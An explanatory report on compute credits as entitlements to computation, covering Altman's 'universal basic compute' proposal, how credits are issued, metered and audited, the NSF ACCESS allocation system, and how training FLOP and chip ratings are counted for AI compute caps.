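# Compute credits: how entitlements to computation could be issued, metered, verified and traded

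## What compute credits are and what a system for them must do

A compute credit is a recorded entitlement to use a stated amount of computation. Public supercomputing centres already ration their machines with such credits, and some proposals for controlling AI would issue them as permits under a legal cap. Credits could also serve as a welfare benefit, though this use has so far only been discussed. In May 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the *All-In* podcast that the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income, the regular cash payment to everyone that he had long supported. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* reports his idea that everybody would get a slice of the computing power behind GPT-7, a model OpenAI had not built, and could use the slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In Swell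 AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he calls what people would own a "productivity slice". TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

Altman's earlier plan, in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), was to tax companies and land and distribute some of the wealth that AI would create. By 2024 he had come to see computation itself as the scarce resource. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he says it will be "the currency of the future" and maybe the most precious commodity in the world. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* traces his interest in handing out compute to a worry that the rich could buy most of the AI if it stays scarce and expensive. The comparison with currency is loose, because chip time can't be saved like money. An hour that nobody uses is lost, so an entitlement to chip time has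 value only if a machine is free when the holder wants to use it.

Altman illustrated the idea with numbers in July 2025, talking to the comedian Theo Von in This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). He imagined the world's AI systems producing 20 quintillion tokens a year, a token being a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes. The ordinary market would get 12 quintillion, and the world's 8 billion people would split the other 8 quintillion equally. They could sell their tokens or pool them for something like an art project. Altman said each person would get 1 trillion tokens, but the division gives 1 billion, or about 2.7 million a day. He said he was making the figures up, and he called the proposal a crazy idea and maybe a bad one.

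Altman offered the token share for only one of two futures. In the other, everyone gets free use of a very strong model and grows richer so fast that it hardly matters who owns the machines. The token share is meant for a future in which most of the value of new cures and new kinds of energy goes to the owners of the computing clusters, but it might not fix that. A billion tokens would give a person a lot of machine work, but no share in a drug discovered with somebody else's tokens. Altman told Von that he would want an ownership share in whatever the AI creates.

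On 30 April 2026, according to Asia Business Daily, Sam Altman told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that his belief in universal basic income had weakened. He was now more interested in "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. Economists call the distribution of equities, or company shares, "universal basic capital". *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes it as giving individuals rights to a share of capital income, and cites a version by Korinek and Lockwood that would spread holdings in AI companies widely.

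Politicians have so far discussed giving the public equity in AI companies, but not compute. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 proposed a public wealth fund. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump was preparing to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half. No legal mechanism existed for either proposal. Shares are still easier to distribute than compute, because companies have counted shares and paid dividends for centuries, whereas a public share in compute would need a unit and a meter that outsiders have reason to trust.

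The newsletter writer Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects to compute as a benefit because, unlike cash, it can't pay the rent. A right to resell would partly solve this by letting holders sell their compute for cash. But on Altman's made-up figures the public would hold two fifths of the world's tokens, and if most people wanted cash they would all be selling into the same market. Weeks also objects to a company running the benefit, because voters can change a programme run by a legislature but not a company's terms of service. Progressives in the US House of Representatives doubted the motives of the billionaires involved, according to Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* (2026). A Slashdot commenter compared a chatbot supplier's enthusiasm for the scheme with the farm lobby's interest in welfare programmes that buy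 its produce.

### What the chips do and how to count it

An AI model is a large collection of numbers called parameters, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers many billions of times. Most of this work happens on GPUs, chips that perform thousands of multiplications at once. In training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data and adjusts the parameters a little after each batch, often for weeks on tens of thousands of chips. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A cap meant to slow the arrival of more powerful models would mainly affect training, while Altman's slice of compute is for inference.

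The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the rate per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in the number format usual for training. Data centres more often sell by the GPU-hour, which is one chip reserved for one hour. The number of FLOP in a GPU-hour depends on the chip's utilisation, the operations it performs as a share of its theoretical maximum. In an hour, an H100 would perform 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP at full utilisation, 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> at 40%, and none if left idle. The customer pays the same rent in each case.

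As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would therefore need 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to supply one person's yearly share of a billion tokens, Altman's corrected figure. That is about 140 GPU-hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation, or about 560 at 10%, so an operator who owes a fixed number of tokens has much more reason to care about utilisation than one who owes GPU-hours.

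### Permits, capacity claims and prepaid balances

People use the word "credit" for three kinds of entitlement. A compute permit gives legal permission to compute under a cap but supplies no machine, much as a carbon allowance lets a power station emit a tonne of carbon dioxide but supplies no coal. A capacity claim obliges a named operator, the organisation running the chips, to provide machine time. Research allocations on public supercomputers are capacity claims, and so is Altman's slice. A prepaid balance is money that the customer can spend only on computing.

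Suppose a law requires a permit for every operation in large-scale AI work, and a company with its own data centre holds permits for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP this year. The company complies if it does that much or less. The scheme therefore depends on evidence that neither this company nor any other exceeded its permits, because a firm that can compute secretly has no reason to buy them. If enough firms can do this, the price of a permit falls towards zero and the cap no longer limits computation.

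A capacity claim fails in another way. A holder redeems a claim for a million tokens from a large, expensive model, but the operator runs a small, cheap one and returns text that looks plausible. This holder needs proof of delivery, and would not mind if the operator had done extra work.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) sets out a scheme for buying inference from strangers with idle graphics cards, where the danger of short delivery is plain. Its answer is deterrence. Audits come unpredictably, and a worker's earnings serve as collateral during a confirmation window. The paper concludes that cheating then does not pay, provided the judge (the test that decides whether a result is genuine) flags honest workers sufficiently less often than it catches cheats. A simplified calculation shows why both rates matter. Let *g* be what a worker saves by cheating on a job, *p* the chance of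 an audit, *C* the collateral at stake, *d* the chance that an audit catches a cheat and *f* the chance that it wrongly flags an honest worker. The cheat expects to lose *pdC* and the honest worker *pfC*, so honesty pays when

*p*(*d* − *f*)*C* > *g*.

If *f* is nearly as large as *d*, no practical amount of collateral helps, because honest workers forfeit theirs almost as often as cheats do. According to the paper, the checking requires only a fraction of one replayed job per worker per day. It would not help the regulator with the permits, however, because replaying submitted jobs reveals nothing about jobs that nobody submitted.

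OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives an example of a prepaid balance. The company offers researchers grants of "up to $1 million in API credits", an API being the interface through which other programs send requests to a model. These credits are denominated in dollars, so the same grant buys twice as much computation if OpenAI halves its prices and half as much if it doubles them. The holder needs a price list and an accurate bill, which ordinary commercial accounting can supply. Only permits and capacity claims are compute credits in the strict sense.

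### The life of one credit

Suppose a government adopts a scheme like Altman's, with shares counted in GPU-hours for simplicity, and a retired teacher decides to give her year's share to a cancer laboratory.

The issuer, the body that creates credits and decides who receives them, enters 500 GPU-hours in a user's account. She has to trust the issuer not to create more credits than the operators have machines to honour, and everyone else has to trust it not to give her a second account.

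Her credit is now recorded in a ledger, a list of accounts and balances. Whoever keeps the ledger could in principle change her balance, so she has to trust the keeper too, unless other people hold copies that would expose a change.

To transfer the credit, she sends the ledger keeper an instruction with a digital signature, which is a number her computer calculates from the instruction and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that instruction. The signature cannot stop her from signing the same 500 hours over to two laboratories, so the ledger keeper has to catch and refuse the second transfer.

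The laboratory submits a job and estimates that it will take 400 GPU-hours. Before the job starts, the operator places a hold on 400 hours in the ledger, much as a hotel blocks a sum on a guest's card at check-in. Without the hold, the laboratory could start five such jobs at once against the same 500 hours. The laboratory relies on the operator to release any hours the job does not use.

Then the job runs, and the operator's meter counts 310 hours. Trust is weakest at this step because the operator both reads the meter and collects the payment. An attestation, which is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it is running, can reduce the problem. It lets the laboratory check that its program ran on the promised kind of chip without relying on the operator's word. The laboratory must still trust the chip maker, which put the secret key into the hardware. And even if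 an attestation shows that the metering software is the approved version, that software may count incorrectly.

Once the job ends, the ledger keeper retires (permanently cancels) 310 hours and frees the other 90, leaving the laboratory with 190. The laboratory and every other holder must trust the keeper not to secretly return retired credits to circulation, where they would add to the claims on the same machines.

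Some months later an auditor checks the recorded use against independent evidence, perhaps the building's electricity consumption. The auditor needs the operator's original logs, and a hash can help confirm that they are. A hash is a short string of fixed length calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. If the operator published a hash of its logs every evening, it cannot later replace them without the auditor being able to tell. But a hash cannot show whether the logs were accurate when it was published, so the check also depends on the auditor's honesty and on the independence of whoever supplied the other evidence, here the electricity company.

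A permit passes through the same stages, but its holder and the operator are often the same company. In that case, there is no customer to dispute the meter readings.

### Overstatement and understatement

An operator that earns money by the GPU-hour gains by reporting more computation than took place. It might bill the laboratory for 310 GPU-hours after providing 250. A company under a cap gains by reporting less computation than it used, so that it appears to stay within its allowance.

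A cloud company may be tempted to overstate a customer's usage on the bill and understate it to the regulator, for example by billing for 310 hours and declaring 150 for the same month. A simple defence is to use one meter reading for both the bill and the permit account, so that any hours the company adds to the bill use up its allowance and it cannot charge for hours it hides. This works as long as buyer and seller are at arm's length. If the customer also wants the work hidden, the two can agree on a low reading and settle the difference privately. The defence also doesn't cover a laboratory that trains models on its own chips, because it sends no bill.

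The two errors also call for different evidence. An operator can show that it performed at least X operations by handing over a job's results and intermediate records, and an auditor can rerun a random sample to see whether they match. This assumes that nobody knows a way to produce the same records with fewer operations. The amounts proven for separate jobs can be added together. To show that it performed at most X operations, the operator has to account for everything its chips did, including anything it would rather hide, because even genuine records don't show that it ran no other jobs.

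In a hypothetical case, a company declares 10,000 H100s and presents the records of a 30-day training run on 6,000 of them at 40% utilisation. The auditor reruns samples and the results match the records, which establishes that the company used at least 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But the other 4,000 chips may have sat idle or trained a second model, and the 6,000 may have done other work with the 60% of their capacity that the run left unused. From the declaration, the auditor can only set an upper limit of 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about four times as much, which is what all 10,000 chips could have done at full speed for 30 days. If the company's permits cover 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the auditor cannot tell whether it broke the law. Better evidence about the declared chips would lower the upper limit, but that limit would still exclude undeclared chips, and a second building that the company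 never declared could hold another 10,000.

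## Research computing: a credit system already in operation

Scientists in the United States already hold compute credits. The National Science Foundation (NSF) helps pay for supercomputers at universities, and since September 2022 it has allocated time on them through a programme called ACCESS. ACCESS issues the credits, while the machines are run by universities and research centres, which it calls resource providers. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the machines that take jobs from a queue did work equivalent to about 2.6 billion credits in 2023.

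### From request to final report

ACCESS accepts requests from US-based researchers and educators in any field, at graduate-student level or above, who belong to an eligible organisation and use its email address. In 2025 it stopped admitting people without an affiliation, so the retired teacher in the earlier example could not open an account. Applicants choose one of four tiers, and larger requests require more paperwork.

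| Tier | Limit | What the applicant writes |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 credits | An abstract |
| Discover | 1,500,000 credits | One page |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 credits | Three to five pages, which expert reviewers read |
| Maximize | No general limit; awards come in units of named machines | A full proposal, which a panel reviews twice a year |

The Explore form takes 10 to 20 minutes, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program*, and approval often comes within a day. ACCESS then credits the project with up to half the tier's limit, or 200,000 credits for Explore. It releases the other half after the project's leader submits a progress report of no more than three pages, so a project that stalls can waste only the first half.

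Before these credits can be used, the leader has to exchange them for units on a particular machine. ACCESS's *Use credits* explains that the operator may approve, modify or decline the exchange. It might decline because the work doesn't suit the machine or because the machine is too busy. An ACCESS Credit therefore becomes a claim on capacity only when an operator accepts it. Even then, ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) says that the machines' availability isn't guaranteed.

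Suppose a graduate student exchanges her first 200,000 credits for time on DeltaAI, a GPU machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. She gets about 1,400 GPU-hours at the rate in the Michigan guide. She submits a job to the scheduler, a program that decides where and when each job runs. If the job takes a whole node (one of the machine's computers, each with four GPUs) for a day, NCSA deducts 96 GPU-hours from her balance under the rule in its *Job Accounting*.

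The operator reports her usage to ACCESS, where she can look it up by user and by period. The report may be late, by 12 to 24 hours on Jetstream2, a machine at Indiana University that provides virtual computers. She still cannot spend the same credits on two machines, because the exchange has already moved them from the central account to an account on one machine.

A project leader with units left over can move them to another machine, as ACCESS's *How-To* describes, or turn them back into credits, according to *ACCESS allocation management*, a guide for members of the Zwicky Transient Facility, an astronomy project. When the project ends, it forfeits whatever remains, and the leader files a final report. Some other US centres reclaim unused time before a project ends. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, the Argonne computing facility can take back up to 15% of a project's unused balance if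 the project has used less than 15% of its award by 1 May. *Allocation Reductions* explains that NERSC, a US Department of Energy centre, also moves unused time between projects during the year, because many fall behind early while others run out.

The Maximize tier skips the credit stage. Its reviewers judge each request on merit, without considering how much machine time is available. If their recommendations far exceed the supply, a formula cuts them, taking proportionally more from large awards and favouring projects with NSF grants. In the round that closed in September 2024, 90 projects received nearly 1.6 billion CPU-hours and more than 4 million GPU-hours, according to ACCESS's *Announcements*. The average project got 90% of what it asked for, and ACCESS had room to award more. These totals are small by the standards of AI companies, since the hypothetical training run described earlier,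 with 6,000 chips for 30 days, would alone take 4.3 million GPU-hours.

### Exchange rates

Boerner, Deems and colleagues (2023), in *ACCESS*, call the credit "a universal currency". ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* puts its value at about one core-hour, meaning one core of an ordinary processor for one hour, or one gigabyte of storage. The actual price varies by machine, and each operator sets its own. ACCESS's *Variable Marketplace RP Documentation* gives the conversion as

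units received = credits spent ÷ exchange rate,

where the exchange rate is the number of credits charged for one unit.

The amount of computing that 1,000 credits provide depends on the machine and the hardware used within it. On Jetstream2, they provide 1,000 hours of one virtual core, or 500 core-hours on its GPU or large-memory machines. On Purdue University's Anvil, they provide 1,000 core-hours at the discounted rate that Guangzhen Jin announced in November 2024. The Michigan guide lists 7 GPU-hours on DeltaAI and 10,000 units on Launch at Texas A&M University for the same number of credits. On Delta, DeltaAI's older neighbour, ACCESS lists a rate for an hour on an H200 chip that is three times the rate for an hour on the older A100.

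Since March 2025, operators have been able to set a base rate and a lower, temporary discount rate. The base rate is meant to stay fairly stable, though an operator can change it when demand shifts. A discount rate needs a start date, an end date and a description. Boerner and colleagues had originally wanted rates to follow supply and demand and to encourage computing when energy is cheap.

A discount on exchanges doesn't reliably fill idle hours, because units bought at the lower rate stay valid for the usual length of the project. Researchers could stock up during a quiet month and all run their jobs in a busy one. Discounts also complicate refunds. Suppose a unit normally takes two credits and a sale halves the rate. A project exchanges 100,000 credits for 100,000 units. If it could return them at the normal rate, it would get 200,000 credits back without computing anything. An issuer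 that allows both sales and returns therefore has to record the rate at which each holder got their units.

To add up usage across machines, White and colleagues convert it into ACCESS Credit Equivalents. One equivalent is one CPU-hour on Expanse, a computer in San Diego. They convert at each machine's base rate, so a temporary discount doesn't distort the totals. But operators choose the base rates. If an operator sets a low rate for a fast machine to attract users, the reports will understate how much computing that machine does relative to Expanse.

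*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of research computing in the UK, describes the ACCESS rates as "benchmark-derived", which would tie them to measured speed. ACCESS doesn't require this in its instructions to operators. It tells each operator to establish a rate and offers help to those with questions. The reference unit is good enough for comparing trends in scientific use, but a cap on computation would need a conversion that operators couldn't choose themselves.

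### Charges for idle machines

ACCESS projects spend credits on the computing they reserve, whether or not they use it. Jetstream2, for example, charges the full rate for a virtual machine whenever it is on, even if nobody is logged in. It charges 75% of that rate while the machine is suspended and 50% while it is stopped. The charge falls to zero only when the machine is shelved, which removes it from the shared hardware. Jetstream2's operators charge for suspended and stopped machines because they still take up space that other users could have had.

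Suppose a researcher needs a machine with eight virtual cores for 10 hours in a week. If she leaves it on all week, she uses 1,344 credits. If she stops it after the 10 hours, she uses 712, most of them for the time when the machine was off. If she shelves it, she uses 80. Many users do neither. Jetstream2 advises teachers to budget for machines that run around the clock, because students will leave them on even if told not to.

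Delta charges for memory in a similar way. A standard unit covers one core and up to 2 gigabytes of memory for an hour, and NCSA bills for the cores or the memory, whichever comes to more. A job that reserves one core and 64 gigabytes is charged as much as a job on 32 cores, because the other 31 cores may have too little memory left for anyone else to use them.

Charging for reserved time, whether or not it is used, is a sensible way to ration a shared machine, since an idle reservation blocks other users just as a busy one does. But the accounts therefore record hours of reserved hardware, not the number of operations performed.

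### How users ask for more than they need

Zachariadis and colleagues studied how this kind of accounting affects users' behaviour in the UK, where the government is linking separately run research computers into a national system. Between February and June 2026, they interviewed people at seven organisations that run, fund or oversee research computing. They also surveyed six system administrators, facility managers or research software engineers and four people from funders, policy bodies and other institutions. Survey respondents said that users regularly request more time than their jobs need. A survey of ten people, most of whom look after users, can't establish how common this is, but the operators they interviewed also described it.

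Users have a good reason to do it. A job that goes to a queue carries a requested running time, and the scheduler usually kills a job that exceeds it. A generous request is insurance against this. The price of the insurance is a longer wait, because a long reservation is harder to fit into the schedule. Zachariadis and colleagues model the choice and consider several penalties for padding. In the simplest, a job that finishes in time is worth

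*V* − *κW* − *α*(*r* − *t*)

to the user, and a job that the scheduler kills is worth nothing. Here *V* is the value of the result, *W* the wait, *κ* the cost of each hour of waiting, *r* the requested time, *t* the actual time and *α* a charge for each hour requested but not used.

For example, suppose a job's result is worth 100, and the job has a 90% chance of needing 5 hours and a 10% chance of needing 9. If waiting time is ignored, a request for 5 hours is worth 90 on average. A request for 9 hours is worth 100 minus 3.6*α*, because the job will leave an average of 3.6 hours unused. The user will therefore pad the request unless the charge, *α*, is above about 2.8 per unused hour. A charge that high also punishes honest users who can't predict their running times, so the researchers want penalties to be gradual and open to appeal, with a grace period for newcomers. They did not include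 this model in their simulations, so how real users would respond is still a guess.

The researchers asked UK operators for job logs, with users' names removed, to use in the simulations. None could release any on workable terms before the project ended, because of privacy rules, administration and the effort involved. The operators were publicly funded and willing to help, so an auditor who relies on voluntary cooperation should expect at least as much trouble.

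The researchers replayed public records of Anvil's jobs from June 2022 to May 2023 under different scheduling rules. Under every rule, jobs filled only about 25% of the available core-time, and the average wait was between 2 and 5 minutes. The records can't show whether credit limits held down demand or whether few people wanted the machine. Anvil's 2024 discount suggests that its operator was still looking for users.

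With so little competition for the machine, the scheduling rule hardly mattered. To test the rules under heavier demand, the researchers generated artificial jobs with a similar structure and packed them more tightly. The average wait was then 113 minutes when jobs ran in order of arrival and 81 minutes when they were prioritised by size. An optimiser that knew all the jobs in advance produced an average of 84 minutes, slightly worse because it minimised a different measure of delay. Each figure comes from a single simulated period, so only the large differences mean much.

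Another test assigned each of 500 jobs a deadline and a scientific value. The optimiser finished them all on time and preserved their full value of 2,388 points. The ordinary rules finished about 340 on time and preserved at most 1,612 points, even though they kept the machine busier and roughly halved the average wait. A credit system that rewards high usage could therefore favour scheduling rules that deliver less scientific value.

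The researchers also simulated two machines, one nearly idle and one overloaded. When every job went to whichever machine would finish it sooner, the average wait fell from 128 minutes to 4, but nearly 6,000 jobs moved from the nearly idle machine to the overloaded one. A stricter rule, which moved a job only if the gain was large and the receiving machine had room, cut those transfers to about 1,750 and kept the average wait to 9 minutes. The study did not measure how much the transfers hurt local users. In ACCESS, an operator can apply a manual version of the stricter rule by turning down an exchange when its machine is full.

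### Programmes elsewhere

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is linking its machines in a similar way. Its federation platform gives researchers a single login and manages allocations across systems, according to Zachariadis and colleagues.

In the US, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot focuses on AI research and uses some of the same machines as ACCESS. According to Jetstream2, the pilot's awards are larger than standard ACCESS awards, with separate types for beginners, research projects and university courses. ACCESS has announced that researchers can also apply through the pilot for time on commercial clouds.

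City governments in China subsidize companies' rented computing by issuing computing vouchers that cover part of the bill. Such a voucher is closer to a prepaid balance than to a compute credit.

### Resale, trust and the missing total

A project can exchange its ACCESS Credits and move units from one machine to another, but it cannot transfer credits or units to another project, and the acceptable use policy bans use of the machines for financial gain. A project leader with spare credits can add a collaborator, but only for work that the project's approved goals cover. Because no one buys or sells credits, the only prices are those that operators post. ACCESS therefore offers no experience with the resale that Altman's token share depends on, in which people sell what they don't use.

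Science gateways are the nearest thing to passing credits on. A gateway is a website that runs jobs for a whole research community from one shared account. CIPRES, a gateway for biologists, gives every registered user 1,000 CPU-hours for a three-month trial, according to its *How to Calculate CPU Usage*. White and colleagues counted 35,185 people who ran queued jobs through gateways between September 2022 and December 2023, three times as many as ran them directly. The true number could be higher, because 13 of the 25 gateways gave no information about their users, or lower, because anyone who used several gateways may have been counted more than once. For jobs from those 13, the central records identify the gateway but not the user.

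ACCESS also trusts operators to report accurately how much computing took place. Because they supply both the usage reports and the scheduler logs, comparing the two could expose a clerical error but not an operator who altered both. The arrangement works because few people have much to gain from cheating. The NSF pays for many of the machines directly, so their operators would profit less from overstating usage than a commercial cloud company would. Users would keep more credits if their usage were understated, but they don't control the measurements.

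Users have more reason to inflate their usage than to hide it. A large unused balance can count against a Maximize project when it next applies. DiRAC, a UK service for physicists and astronomers, cancels unused credits every quarter and reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. A project close to the threshold might run a few pointless jobs, but it would have little reason to hide real ones, whereas a company under a cap would have a reason to hide them.

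A regulator also couldn't learn the total work done on a machine from ACCESS's records, because they cover only ACCESS projects and the machines have other users. Delta's time is split between ACCESS, the NAIRR pilot and researchers at the University of Illinois, according to NCSA's *Delta Allocations*. The OSG Open Science Pool, which spreads small jobs over many sites, provides hundreds of millions of core-hours, yet White and colleagues found only about 53,000 credits' worth of ACCESS use there in 16 months. To put an upper bound on a machine's work, an auditor would need the usage records of everybody else who used it.

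## The unit: what one credit measures

A cap needs a stricter unit than the ACCESS Credit. The FLOP seems the natural choice because it counts the arithmetic itself, though developers usually estimate the FLOP in a training run, and the result depends on the method, the chip rating and what they include.

### Two ways to count training FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Developers may base the estimate on the model's architecture or on the hardware used.

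The architecture method suits a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the FLOP, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 includes the two operations per parameter that inference also needs. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In the Commission's example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and for those *P* should be the number in use.

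The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. The Commission treats attention as negligible if the model has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once, but practically every language model passes that test. Comparing one twelfth of the token count with the width of the model's layers is more informative. If the layers are 10,000 numbers wide and the model reads 120,000 tokens at once, attention roughly doubles the computation.

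The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*,

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak rate and *U* the utilisation. The two methods are less independent than they look. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the architecture estimate by what the chips could have done at their peak, and putting that figure into the second formula simply returns the first answer.

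The European Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. This margin is tolerable for a legal threshold because it affects only models near the threshold. For a company with permits for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 30% is the amount of computation that about 2,900 H100s perform in a month at 40% utilisation.

### The peak rate of a chip

The earlier upper limit of 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for 10,000 H100s over 30 days (7.2 million GPU-hours) is based on a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) per chip. That is the usual figure for 16-bit arithmetic, and the Commission uses it too. At 40% utilisation, the same chips would perform 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in that time.

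NVIDIA's data sheet gives a higher figure for the H100, 1,979 teraFLOP/s "with sparsity". At this rate, the chip skips half the multiplications because the developer has set two of every four parameters to zero, but few developers do this in training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), a proposal for tradable AI allowances, gives a much lower maximum of 133.8 teraFLOP/s. That is the rate of the chip's general-purpose circuits, but nearly all the multiplication in AI runs on its tensor cores, which are about seven times as fast.

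| Peak rate used | 10,000 chips, 30 days, full utilisation | At 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 133.8 teraFLOP/s (general-purpose circuits) | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 989 teraFLOP/s (dense) | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 1,979 teraFLOP/s (sparse) | 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

A regulator who took 133.8 as the ceiling would conclude that the company could not have exceeded 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, when it had done three times as much. The error also affects estimates of how many chips a service needs. Bornstein and Bedi put an average chatbot query at 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP and say that an H100 at half its maximum would take about 3 seconds. It would take 12 seconds on their own figures, or 1.6 seconds at half the tensor-core rate.

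A law that issues credits in FLOP has to list the peak rate of every chip it covers and specify which circuits and which kind of arithmetic each rate refers to.

### Which operations count

There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. The EU also counts fine-tuning, the later training on selected material, and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

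The Commission leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and research done only to learn something. It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. These exclusions make sense for deciding whether one model is powerful enough to regulate. But a cap on a company's total computing would have to include the experiments, since they use the same chips and lead to better models. The parent model's training shouldn't be counted again toward the smaller model, because its developer would already have used permits for it.

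The Commission also excludes arithmetic that developers repeat to save memory. They often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. This exclusion affects metering because the chip does perform the extra arithmetic, which can add up to a third to the formula's total. A company could therefore have two correct totals for the same run, and its permits should specify which one they cover.

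### Long and short numbers

Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths, from 64 bits down to 4. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply. An H100 performs dense 8-bit arithmetic at 1,979 teraFLOP/s, twice its 16-bit rate.

The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever the number format. A developer who moves a training run from 16 to 8 bits might finish in half the time but would use just as many FLOP credits. Charging in proportion to the number of bits would halve the credits used. One set of coefficients suggested for an international limit on training falls between these two methods. It counts an 8-bit multiplication as 1 standard FLOP, a 4-bit one as 0.7, a 16-bit one as 1.2, a 32-bit one as 1.3 and a 64-bit one as 1.33, so moving from 16 to 8 bits would save 17%. Ideally the coefficients would come from training runs that differ only in format, so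 that the charge reflects how much each operation improves the model.

For a permit, counting all operations equally or weighting them by measured coefficients seems better than counting bits. Developers can train good models with low-precision numbers, so counting bits would let them do nearly twice as much useful work under the same cap.

A count of operations is hard to interpret if it omits the number format. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov tried to work out how many chips this implied, but he had to guess whether Anthropic meant 8-bit or 16-bit operations.

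### Chip-hours and chip ratings

Counting GPU-hours avoids these disputes, because an operator only needs to know which chips it reserved and for how long. The unit rewards good engineering, since a company that raises utilisation from 40% to 50% gets 25% more computation from the same credits. It also rewards buying the newest chips, so a cap in plain GPU-hours would loosen with every new generation.

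The remedy is to weight each hour by the chip's rating. US export rules already have one, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The TPP formula doubles it because each step is two operations. The rules use the dense rate and take whichever format gives the highest result. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit result is the same, since the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. On newer chips, the two formats give different results. Nesov puts the 8-bit rate of Nvidia's Rubin chips at 4.4 times the 16-bit rate. If that is right, a company that trained on them in 16 bits would be charged for more than twice the performance it could use.

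TPP is a rate, so a credit would have to be measured in TPP-hours or, more clearly, H100-equivalent hours. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, adds up different types of chip by multiplying each type's TPP by the number sold. Its database put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

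*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload in GPU-hours by chip type, convert the total to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish the share spent on making models more capable. The proposal counts idle chips separately and calls for companies to publish the conversion ratios so an auditor can check them. As with the ACCESS exchange rates, too low a ratio for the newest chips would understate the work done on them, even if every logged hour were correct.

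No single ratio is right for all work. The ratios below follow from Nvidia's ratings for the H100 and the specifications in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*.

| Basis of comparison | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense operations per second, fastest format | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| TPP | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Memory size | 1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The H100 and H200 have the same logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, as the think tank IFP explains. The H200 is better at inference because it has more and faster memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls counting operations "only half the story" because memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic circuits, also matters. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read all the parameters in use. An H100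 needs about 21 milliseconds to read 70 billion parameters at one byte each. In that time it could do nearly 300 times the arithmetic that the token requires. Operators serve many users at once to use this spare capacity.

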